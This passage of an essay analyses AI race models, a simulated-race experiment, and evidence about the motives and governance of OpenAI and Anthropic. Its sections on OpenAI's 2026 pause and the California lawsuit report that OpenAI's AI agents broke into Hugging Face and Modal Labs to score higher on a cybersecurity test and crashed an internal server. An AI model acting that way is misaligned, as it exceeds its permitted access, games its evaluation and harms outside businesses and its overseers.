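N is the number of players, π is the value of winning relative to the harm of a catastrophe for the most eager player, and α measures how decisively the stronger technology wins. If π is 0.1, even the most eager player thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, so it would accept at most a 9 percent risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into certain victory. With two players and an α of 3, the risk is 6.7 percent. With an α of 30, where a small advantage nearly settles the contest, the risk is 42 percent. In that case, each player takes a far greater risk than the prize is worth to it, because it would otherwise lose to a rival taking a slightly greater risk. If α is high enough, the players drop all restrictions.

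A single developer in this model would stay completely safe, and risk is highest with two developers as long as π is at most 1. With an α of 30, the risk falls from 42 percent with two developers to 21 percent with ten. Each developer has less reason to loosen safety slightly when it has more rivals, because doing so is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a catastrophe would kill the developer in either case.

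The finding about the number of firms is fragile, and Polborn himself helped to reach the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. However, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too. A leader's known scruples might help to make such a commitment believable.

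Polborn's result about equal restrictions depends on several assumptions. His players move simultaneously, which allows an equilibrium of total recklessness, since nobody gains by being the only careful one. If they move in turn, only the safest equilibrium remains. He also assumes that the only downside of loosening restrictions is the added danger. If loosening them also requires expensive investment, players who care much less about winning may stay more cautious than the most eager one, and a high enough cost prevents total recklessness.

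The assumption that matters most for motives is that only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger. This describes some kinds of misuse well, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. It describes accidents less well. If each company's system might escape control separately, a company that improves its safeguards makes the world safer even if its rival does nothing, so a company that cares about the world has a reason to stay stricter than its rival. Even under Polborn's assumptions, the most reckless player's motives remain decisive, since a lower π for that player can make everyone safer.

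### An experiment with a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. Most of the others had timed out or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

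The prize for winning was 100 units of play money, worth £2, while a round paid at most 2.4 units. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With the 90 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 percent chance of losing everything.

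Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60. But from the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The researchers also couldn't predict anyone's choices from an earlier test of willingness to gamble. In the group with a maximum of 10 percent, the rate was 64 percent, but the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum of 60.

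They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player at an average position in the race had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was statistically significant in the full analysis, which accounted for players' first choices (p = 0.048), but not in the one that didn't (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone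 relies on them.

The experiment gives the structural argument some support, because the rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the player's taste for risk did. But a taste for risk isn't the same as selfishness. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to choose between winning and protecting strangers. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition.

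Self-interest doesn't explain all of the behaviour either. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated what would happen if players could choose only among four simple strategies. With the 90 percent maximum, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither would ever play Unsafe. Real participants played Unsafe more than half the time. Some may have misjudged the odds, and some may simply have wanted to win.

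### Which companies stay in the race

In the race models, the set of competitors is fixed, but competition might also determine who can compete. Hermle argues this in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, an essay from July 2024. A company that wants to influence how the most advanced AI is built has to stay at the frontier, where it can attract the best researchers and learn what new models can do. That takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, big investors can pay for, and they have to justify the expense to their shareholders. If Microsoft had serious reason to believe that an AI company might refuse to release a model worth billions for altruistic reasons, it would do better to fund a different company or build the model itself.

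In Hermle's view, even a company whose leaders care about safety must act as though it cared only about profit, or its backers will move their money and computers elsewhere and its researchers will follow. Hermle thinks it is a mistake to attribute OpenAI's growing commercialism to Sam Altman being unusually deceptive, because another chief executive would have had to satisfy the same backers. Hermle expects people who blame Altman to be disappointed again by the next company they trust. On this account, nobody has to be wicked for this to happen, because employees who want to keep their salaries, shares and influence will avoid proposing anything that would seriously hurt the business.

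Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has described two effects of stronger competition. Some competitors can't keep up and drop out, and those that remain put more into winning and less into everything else they value. These effects reinforce each other if the companies that drop out were the least willing to give up their other values. Dafoe defines competitive pressure as how much a little more investment would raise a company's chance of winning if its rivals' investment stayed fixed. The pressure is low when the contest is mostly luck or when a company is too far ahead or behind for extra effort to matter. It is highest when rivals are nearly even.

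How fast this happens depends on how companies pay for growth. Suppose two companies start with equal computing power. One doubles it every year, while the other spends more on safety and grows by a factor of 1.9. After five years, the second still has 77 percent as much computing power as the first, so it can still compete. If backers can move billions of dollars from the second company to the first within months, the second could fail much sooner. Hermle's argument therefore works only if backers notice how much a company gives up for safety, dislike it, and have a better place to invest.

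Competition makes motives irrelevant only if investors also know what maximises profit. Nobody knows whether a company will earn more over ten years by releasing a model in March or by testing it until September and avoiding a scandal. A persuasive chief executive can tell investors that caution is good business, or that it is bad business, and may keep their funding for years before anyone finds out whether that was right. The need to please investors rules out very large sacrifices, but it leaves leaders a good deal of room to follow their own preferences.

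### Where leaders' motives still matter

Whether a race forces its members to be reckless depends on how they weigh winning against disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by someone who teaches philosophy, works this out for two sides that can each build a superintelligence or pause. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss if the winner's AI kills everyone, and p the probability that it will. If the other side pauses, building is better than pausing when (1 − p) × W > p × D, which means when p is below

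W / (W + D).

Below this threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by building, no matter what the other does. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would rather pause as long as the other pauses too. The threshold is 50 percent if D equals W, 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other before it will pause.

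For a selfish executive, this threshold is his break-even risk, where D is the life he would otherwise have had and W is the extra life that AI would give him. If two selfish executives with a break-even risk of 45 percent lead the two sides and both put the risk at 20 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither will keep a promise to pause unless somebody enforces it. At the same 20 percent, two leaders who think extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good could stop once each was confident that the other would, but a selfish leader facing one of them would build.

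The post argues that an agreement is feasible because most heads of Western AI companies have said publicly that AI might escape human control. But those statements are about p and reveal little about how the executives weigh D against W.

Competition also does less harm when customers want safety. A critic of Dafoe's argument pointed out that people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and competition pushes companies to supply what buyers want. Dafoe agreed that competition will encourage safety if it helps a company win, but said he was concerned with the safety that doesn't also improve performance. Buyers don't always want much safety even for themselves. When Ford first offered seat belts as a $27 option, about 2 percent of its buyers took them. Buyers have even less reason to pay to protect strangers from a pathogen. A selfish company and a kind one will both make a chatbot that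 follows instructions reliably, because customers will pay for it, but they will differ over safeguards that mainly benefit people who aren't customers.

A long lead gives a company's leaders more freedom too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a company that knows how far ahead it is spends its whole lead on safety, because extra speed has no other benefit once it is sure of winning. A real company could use an eight-month lead to test its model, or it could release the model at once and collect eight months of extra revenue. Its rivals don't force either choice. Motives therefore matter more the further ahead a company is, and least in close races, where a careful leader would be most useful.

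Some leaders are also hard for investors to remove. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can sell their shares if they dislike his decisions, but they can't outvote him. Hermle's argument is weaker for a company like that, especially when it can pay for its own computers with advertising profits. An article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, relays a different view, that a chief executive will get rid of any internal safety team unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance him. If that is right, his character matters a great deal. A founder whom nobody can dismiss can be more careful or take greater risks than his investors would like.

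## What is known about the motives of the people who run AI companies?

Competition leaves the leaders of AI companies some room to follow their own preferences, so those preferences matter. Their current statements are poor evidence, because executives who say they are worried about humanity find it easier to hire researchers, reassure legislators and win customers, whether or not they are worried. Better evidence comes from what leaders said before they had money at stake, what they wrote when they didn't expect anyone else to read it, and what they have given up.

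### How much an act reveals

A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a motive because it requires a sacrifice that someone without that motive would not make. Expense alone does not make an act a costly signal. If a company spends $1 billion on a safeguard because its insurers insist, the spending reveals nothing about the company's concern for strangers.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let A be the chance that an altruistic developer would perform the act, and S the chance that a self-interested one would. An observer who sees the act should update the odds that the developer is altruistic as follows:

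new odds = old odds × A / S.

An observer might start out thinking that a company is equally likely to be altruistic or self-interested. If an altruistic company would turn down a certain contract with 60 percent probability and a self-interested one with 20 percent, a refusal raises the probability that the company is altruistic from 50 to 75 percent. If the probabilities of suspending work after a serious accident are 95 and 80 percent, a suspension raises it only from 50 to 54 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an observer can still ask what a selfish company would have done in the same position.

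An executive may also sincerely believe in a danger and still be unwilling to give anything up to protect others from it. When Musk said he would like to be alive to see the result of AI even if it was bad for humanity, he took the danger seriously without offering any sacrifice. In the safeguard example, a warning is evidence about how likely the executive thinks an accident is, but only a sacrifice is evidence about w, the weight he gives to other people's losses.

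### What leaders said before they had companies

Cynics think that AI executives invented or exaggerated the danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. Alexander argues that all these explanations are false, partly because the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies. His best example is Amodei's conversation with MIRI in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed and long before Anthropic did.

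Altman's early statements are less clear-cut. *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces two posts he wrote before OpenAI was founded. In the first, from February 2015, he explained why people should fear machine intelligence and called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Musk to propose a Manhattan Project for AI.

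The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the *New Yorker* in April 2026, discuss this period in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz says the scientists best able to build advanced AI were among the people most frightened of it, so Altman had to tell them he was frightened too. Musk, who was also afraid of AI, became one of OpenAI's largest donors. Altman may well have meant what he wrote, but expressing fear was already useful to him.

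Alexander's other main argument is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. LeCun, who runs an AI company, isn't worried. Alexander describes Hinton and Bengio as unaffiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he left to warn people about AI.

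If talk of extinction were a good way to sell AI, the heads of the largest technology companies should be doing it too, but most have played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, said the same year that he had never worried about the technology. The comparison isn't perfect, because a start-up that needs billions of dollars may gain more from dramatic claims than an established company does. But together with the survey, it makes it unlikely that the warnings are purely a marketing plot.

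These arguments are evidence that the belief is sincere, but not of what anyone would give up because of it. A person who has feared AI since 2013 might have wanted to be the one who builds it for just as long. Public statements also change. Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, Altman said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and the only drawback of AI he specified in an essay the next year was disruption to jobs. He may have changed his mind as he learned how the systems behaved, or he may have found that investors preferred an optimistic chief executive.

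### Brockman's notes and the Musk lawsuit

The most revealing private records became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in August 2024. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and accused them of breaking promises to keep it a nonprofit. In a January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted private notes Brockman wrote in 2017.

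By then the founders had begun to think AGI would cost more than donors would give, and they were arguing about how to reorganise. In September Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On 20 September Musk told the others he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He wrote that they could either go off on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it.

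In November, after talking with Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He didn't want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they changed it three months later, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

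These notes are good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich, but weaker evidence that he wanted nothing else, since he also worried about honesty, who should control OpenAI and getting back to work. Setting up a for-profit company doesn't prove greed either, because someone who cared only about humanity might have done the same if he believed that a nonprofit couldn't afford to build AGI.

The apparent deception is harder to excuse. Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive Musk about the nonprofit. But at that stage of the lawsuit she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so she was deciding only that a jury should hear the claim.

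OpenAI's 2019 arrangement also looks less selfless in the court record than in the company's public statements. An OpenAI witness testified that the cap on profits was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining returns only after the company reached it. When Altman told Microsoft about his commercial plans in 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent for "a closed, for profit thing".

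Musk's motives are open to question too. He suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in early 2018, and the other founders refused. He started a rival, xAI, in 2023. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI maintained throughout the trial that the real purpose of his lawsuit was to damage a competitor.

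The trial didn't resolve who had deceived whom. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. She said substantial evidence supported that finding, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors therefore never considered whether the founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. Musk said he would appeal.

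Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman testified his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and that Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Altman has said publicly that he owns no stake in the company. If that is true, he is unlikely to be running it mainly to make money from its shares, though a self-interested leader may want power or standing instead.

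### The *New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman

Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself many times. They hoped to explain why OpenAI's board suddenly fired him in 2023, days before he returned as chief executive. They told WNYC Studios that they found a long series of incidents that had led colleagues to distrust him, rather than a single act that explained the firing. Farrow said that most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on what Altman told them.

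Some of the incidents are trivial. Colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion ping-pong player and then being one of the worst in the office. He says the claim was probably a joke. People also made serious allegations that he had concealed some of his financial interests and had deceived board members and executives about the safety testing a product required.

Altman's harshest critics called him sociopathic, while milder ones thought he was a bad manager whose conflicting promises would harm any large company. The article also quotes Altman's defenders, and Farrow himself doubts that Altman is so Machiavellian. In their interviews, Altman talked about a deep-rooted wish to please people and said he had changed over time.

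Even if all the allegations are true, a person can be dishonest without being selfish. A leader might tell each group what it wants to hear because he wants power, because he is trying to hold together a project he believes will benefit everyone, or because he hates conflict. The allegations do make Altman's own words weaker evidence about his motives, both his fearful posts of 2015 and his more cheerful statements since.

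The investigation also covers Page Hedley's 2017 proposal for a coalition of AI labs. Hedley says Brockman responded by asking how OpenAI would win. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* summarises the *New Yorker*'s report that Brockman then proposed enriching OpenAI by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because it would be dangerous not to.

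OpenAI called this account ridiculous and said that people had at most discussed in general terms how to encourage cooperation between nations. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and Hedley had been arguing for the opposite course, so neither is a neutral witness. But the *New Yorker* says it also reviewed documents from the time. By its account, the plan was popular with executives, who abandoned it only after employees talked about quitting.

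If that account is right, some of OpenAI's leaders were willing to consider making an arms race more likely in order to raise money, less than two years after founding a nonprofit to benefit humanity. It also means their employees stopped them. A company that depends on a few hundred researchers who are hard to replace can't easily do what those researchers find appalling, so it may behave better than its leaders would choose to.

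### Sincere people in a selfish company

Some people in the safety community think that executives' sincerity makes little difference. In their model, an AI company behaves as if it were maximising its own power, even if its employees and perhaps its leaders mean well. Its safety research, published policies and staff's sense of responsibility affect what it does as long as they require little sacrifice. When one of them seriously threatens the company's ability to build more capable systems, the company weakens or abandons it, and people inside find reasons why this was the responsible thing to do. Anyone too principled to accept those reasons resigns or loses their job.

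The model explains how someone could visit an AI company, meet dozens of thoughtful people working on expensive safety projects, and still be wrong to trust it. A company can spend $100 million on safety research without being altruistic if the research doesn't delay a release. The model's supporters therefore look for cases where safety conflicted with power, and their main evidence is the promises that AI companies have broken or weakened in the past few years.

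One critic of the model agrees that safety work can't interfere much with building more capable systems, but thinks it can still do a lot of good. In this critic's experience, people who build new AI models hate it when a safety review delays a release, but mind much less if safety researchers take 5 percent of the computing power. At a frontier developer, that is enough for a great deal of research. Another objection is that companies often can't tell which of several strategies would bring them the most power, so their leaders can choose based on their values.

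The model can also become impossible to refute, because its supporters could dismiss any sacrifice by a company as minor or as a clever investment in its reputation. One supporter did say in advance what would count against the model. In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, this person wrote that their opinion of the company would improve if it kept its contract without giving in, then or later, or if it lost the contract at great cost and remained a frontier developer.

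### The costly acts of 2026

In February, a dispute broke out between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which it was supplying with its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or to launch autonomous weapons. According to WNYC Studios, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon called Anthropic a national security risk, President Trump barred the federal government from using its tools, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon.

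According to Marantz, Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Altman had also written to OpenAI's staff that he would insist on the same limits and still wanted a deal, so he was not necessarily being two-faced.

Anthropic's refusal is fairly good evidence that its leaders are willing to lose business over a principle, because most companies that cared only about profit would have tried hard to avoid a public fight with a customer that could ban them from all federal work. A selfish company might still have refused if it feared that its researchers would leave, hoped that other customers would admire its principles, or worried that giving in once would invite more demands. A more cynical interpretation is that Anthropic was trying to establish its own power against the government's.

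Anthropic also remains a frontier developer, so the outcome is some evidence against the power-maximising model. How strong that evidence is depends on how much the lost business was worth. The principle concerned what a customer could do with an existing AI model. Anthropic didn't have to stop training new models or let a rival overtake it, sacrifices that many safety plans would require.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 reveals less about motive. The company's AI agents had broken into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause model training.

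A self-interested company would very probably have paused too. Its system had just attacked other businesses, which might sue, and a second attack could bring in regulators. Fortune had also noted in May that the verdict in Musk's lawsuit could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. A company hoping to do that has an especially strong reason to avoid another scandal.

The same would be true if a company shelved a finished model after its safety tests gave worrying results. It would lose revenue, but a selfish company would also hold back a product that might expose it to lawsuits. Either act would be stronger evidence of altruism if the company went beyond what a cautious lawyer would advise, for example by keeping training suspended after fixing the fault, while a competitor caught up.

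After the breach, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. Many people suspect that AI companies make such calls out of self-interest. Whatever the motive, a company gives up little by saying this until it slows down without knowing whether its rivals will follow.

Some individuals have shown their motives more clearly than any company has. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". These choices are hard to explain by self-preservation because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, one engineer's resignation barely changes his own chance of dying.

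But Kokotajlo and Coxon didn't run the companies they left. Alexander counts dozens of similar departures, which suggests that quite a few people in the industry will give up a fortune for what they think is right. The departures are also worrying, because if the people most willing to make sacrifices keep leaving, those who stay long enough to run the companies may be less willing to make them than the average person who joined.

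### Differences between companies and over time

Most of this evidence is about OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit exposed its founders' private messages and the *New Yorker* investigated its chief executive. Anthropic's leaders may look better partly because no court case has made their diaries public. Some evidence about Amodei predates Anthropic. Alexander writes that Amodei led a safety faction at OpenAI, which usually lost to a business faction led by Brockman. In Alexander's account, Amodei was anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisted that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Someone who only wanted to get ahead at OpenAI would probably have taken a more popular position.

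Less is known about the leaders of other companies. By one account, Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which promised an ethics board. If that is true, it was a costly signal, although Google's money and computers must also have attracted him. Mark Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". A leader who doesn't believe in a danger won't make sacrifices to prevent it, however kind he is, so the lack of such sacrifices is little evidence of how much he cares about others.

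People's motives also change, or at least their conduct does. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, according to Marantz. Two years later, Brockman left a talk with him convinced that they wanted a for-profit company. By 2023 Sutskever was rallying the board against Altman, because he didn't think Altman should have final control over OpenAI's technology. An observer who had seen only one of these episodes could have reached a different view of his motives depending on which one it was.

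The stakes have changed even more. When Brockman wondered how to reach $1 billion, OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to give him, and his shares are now worth almost $30 billion. We can't tell from his 2017 notes how much of that he would give up today to reduce a risk to strangers, or from Amodei's 2013 warnings whether he would stop Anthropic just short of AGI if a rival were a month behind. Neither man has had to make that choice yet, and they may not know themselves what they would do.

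## Do companies keep their safety promises when keeping them is costly?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic foresaw that money might tempt them or their successors, so they tried to limit what their companies could do. They set up corporate structures that gave people with no shares in the company the legal power to overrule or replace its managers. They also made public promises, above all in voluntary safety policies.

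Directors, trustees and sometimes a state attorney general can enforce a corporate structure, in court if necessary. Voluntary policies mostly lack such enforcers. Employees can resign and journalists can embarrass the company, but its managers decide what a policy means and when to rewrite it.

A self-interested developer will keep a promise as long as

K < d × R,

where K is the cost of keeping it, d is the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and R is what the company would then lose in fines, staff, customers or reputation. Suppose a discovered breach would cost the company $100 million. If outsiders have an 80 percent chance of discovering it, the company will spend up to $80 million to keep its word, but it won't hold back a model worth $5 billion. If the chance is 5 percent, it will spend only $5 million. An altruistic developer might keep the promise at a much higher price.

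### How OpenAI's board lost to its employees

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company that built and sold OpenAI's models, and investors had no vote on the board's members. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a board seat.

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and Microsoft then offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to go. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman,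 signed the employees' letter making the threat. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't control where his colleagues worked or where Microsoft spent its money. The 700 employees who sided with him would have lost their stakes in the company if it had collapsed, but many also admired him, and the directors had barely explained their decision. We therefore can't conclude that money was the employees' main reason.

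Fried and Reiter believe OpenAI's directors removed its leader in 2023 partly out of concern for safety, but the *New Yorker*'s reporters found that the reason was mostly accumulated distrust. The directors weren't trying to stop a particular dangerous model, so nobody knows whether employees would have opposed them if they had been. Employees' power over the company protects the public only when they want the right thing. They had reportedly used it to restrain OpenAI's leaders over the plan to play world powers against one another, but they later used it to restore the leader the board had removed.

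### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns lasted six years. In late 2024, investors provided another $6.6 billion, but The Conversation reports that this money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary for-profit company without a cap. If OpenAI had kept the cap, it would have owed billions of dollars and probably struggled to raise more. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

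OpenAI couldn't reorganise entirely as it liked, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could object. They obtained 20 concessions before letting the plan proceed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the result is contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's original proposal.

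OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider society's interests as well as shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the corporation. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued that stake at $130 billion. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

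In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the corporation's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' money, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. A San Francisco court hears disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms make the committee's powers much harder to withdraw than a voluntary policy.

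The main weakness is that the people on the nonprofit's board are supposed to supervise themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the nonprofit and the corporation began with the same directors except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and may not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only the nonprofit. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an unfavourable review of the deal's first year, treats this as the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

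Kolter testified during the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two model delays, and that its questions had delayed other models. He recalled no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee has some effect, but outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respected the committee's authority, or that it asked only for delays that cost the company little.

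Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company. This matters because a committee can stop only what it knows about. On 27 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test involved in the attack but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Whether the committee had any part in these decisions is not public.

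On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had made the agreement with OpenAI, sued the company over the attack. He blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replies in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that he is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If courts accept the deception argument, voluntary promises will become enforceable, but companies may respond by promising less.

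### Anthropic's trust and its kill switch

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, appoints directors to its board. But a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can abolish the Trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

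Fried and Reiter object that both companies raise billions from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up for humanity. Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter share this worry, but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to investors and have no financial reason to be careful.

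The only earlier example found is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions in market value. A year later, Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. The directors' decision had hurt investors and had the opposite of its intended effect.

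Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out the value of investors' stakes and then lost their seats. Several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, although nobody knows how it would have behaved if the board had not fired Altman.

Both stories show that guardians can lose a fight they start, but the kill switch solves that problem mainly for investors. Suppose Anthropic's trustees want to hold back a model that investors expect to earn $20 billion. If enough investors would rather abolish the Trust than lose the money, the trustees have to back down or lose their power. So they can insist only on as much caution as investors will tolerate, which may be little more than a company without trustees would choose. Fried and Reiter themselves expect the switch to deter trustees from doing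 too much.

The evidence supports at least as well a different remedy, which is to give guardians good information, their own staff and the power to delay one release. OpenAI's directors tried to replace the chief executive of a company whose staff could leave with him. Guardians with these powers could intervene earlier and over something smaller. That would give them stronger control of the mission, even though it would probably lead to fewer dramatic fights. Kolter's two delays suggest that this can work, at least when the delay isn't too expensive.

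Some people in the safety community have concluded that nobody should trust Anthropic unless it changes its governance. One of them sees the company as the community's second betrayal, after OpenAI, and blames human nature, arguing that almost anyone offered billions of dollars and the thrill of building superintelligence would find an excuse to accept. A critic replied that most people wouldn't risk everyone's lives for money, just as most wouldn't run a campaign to get young people to smoke, but admitted that it is hard to tell because few people ever have the opportunity.

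If almost anyone would give in, choosing nicer founders won't solve the problem, and control has to rest with people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic's trustees don't profit from it, but the stockholders who can abolish the Trust do. If people who would give in are unusual, the safety community could instead try to get better at recognising them before helping them.

### A fifth of the computing power

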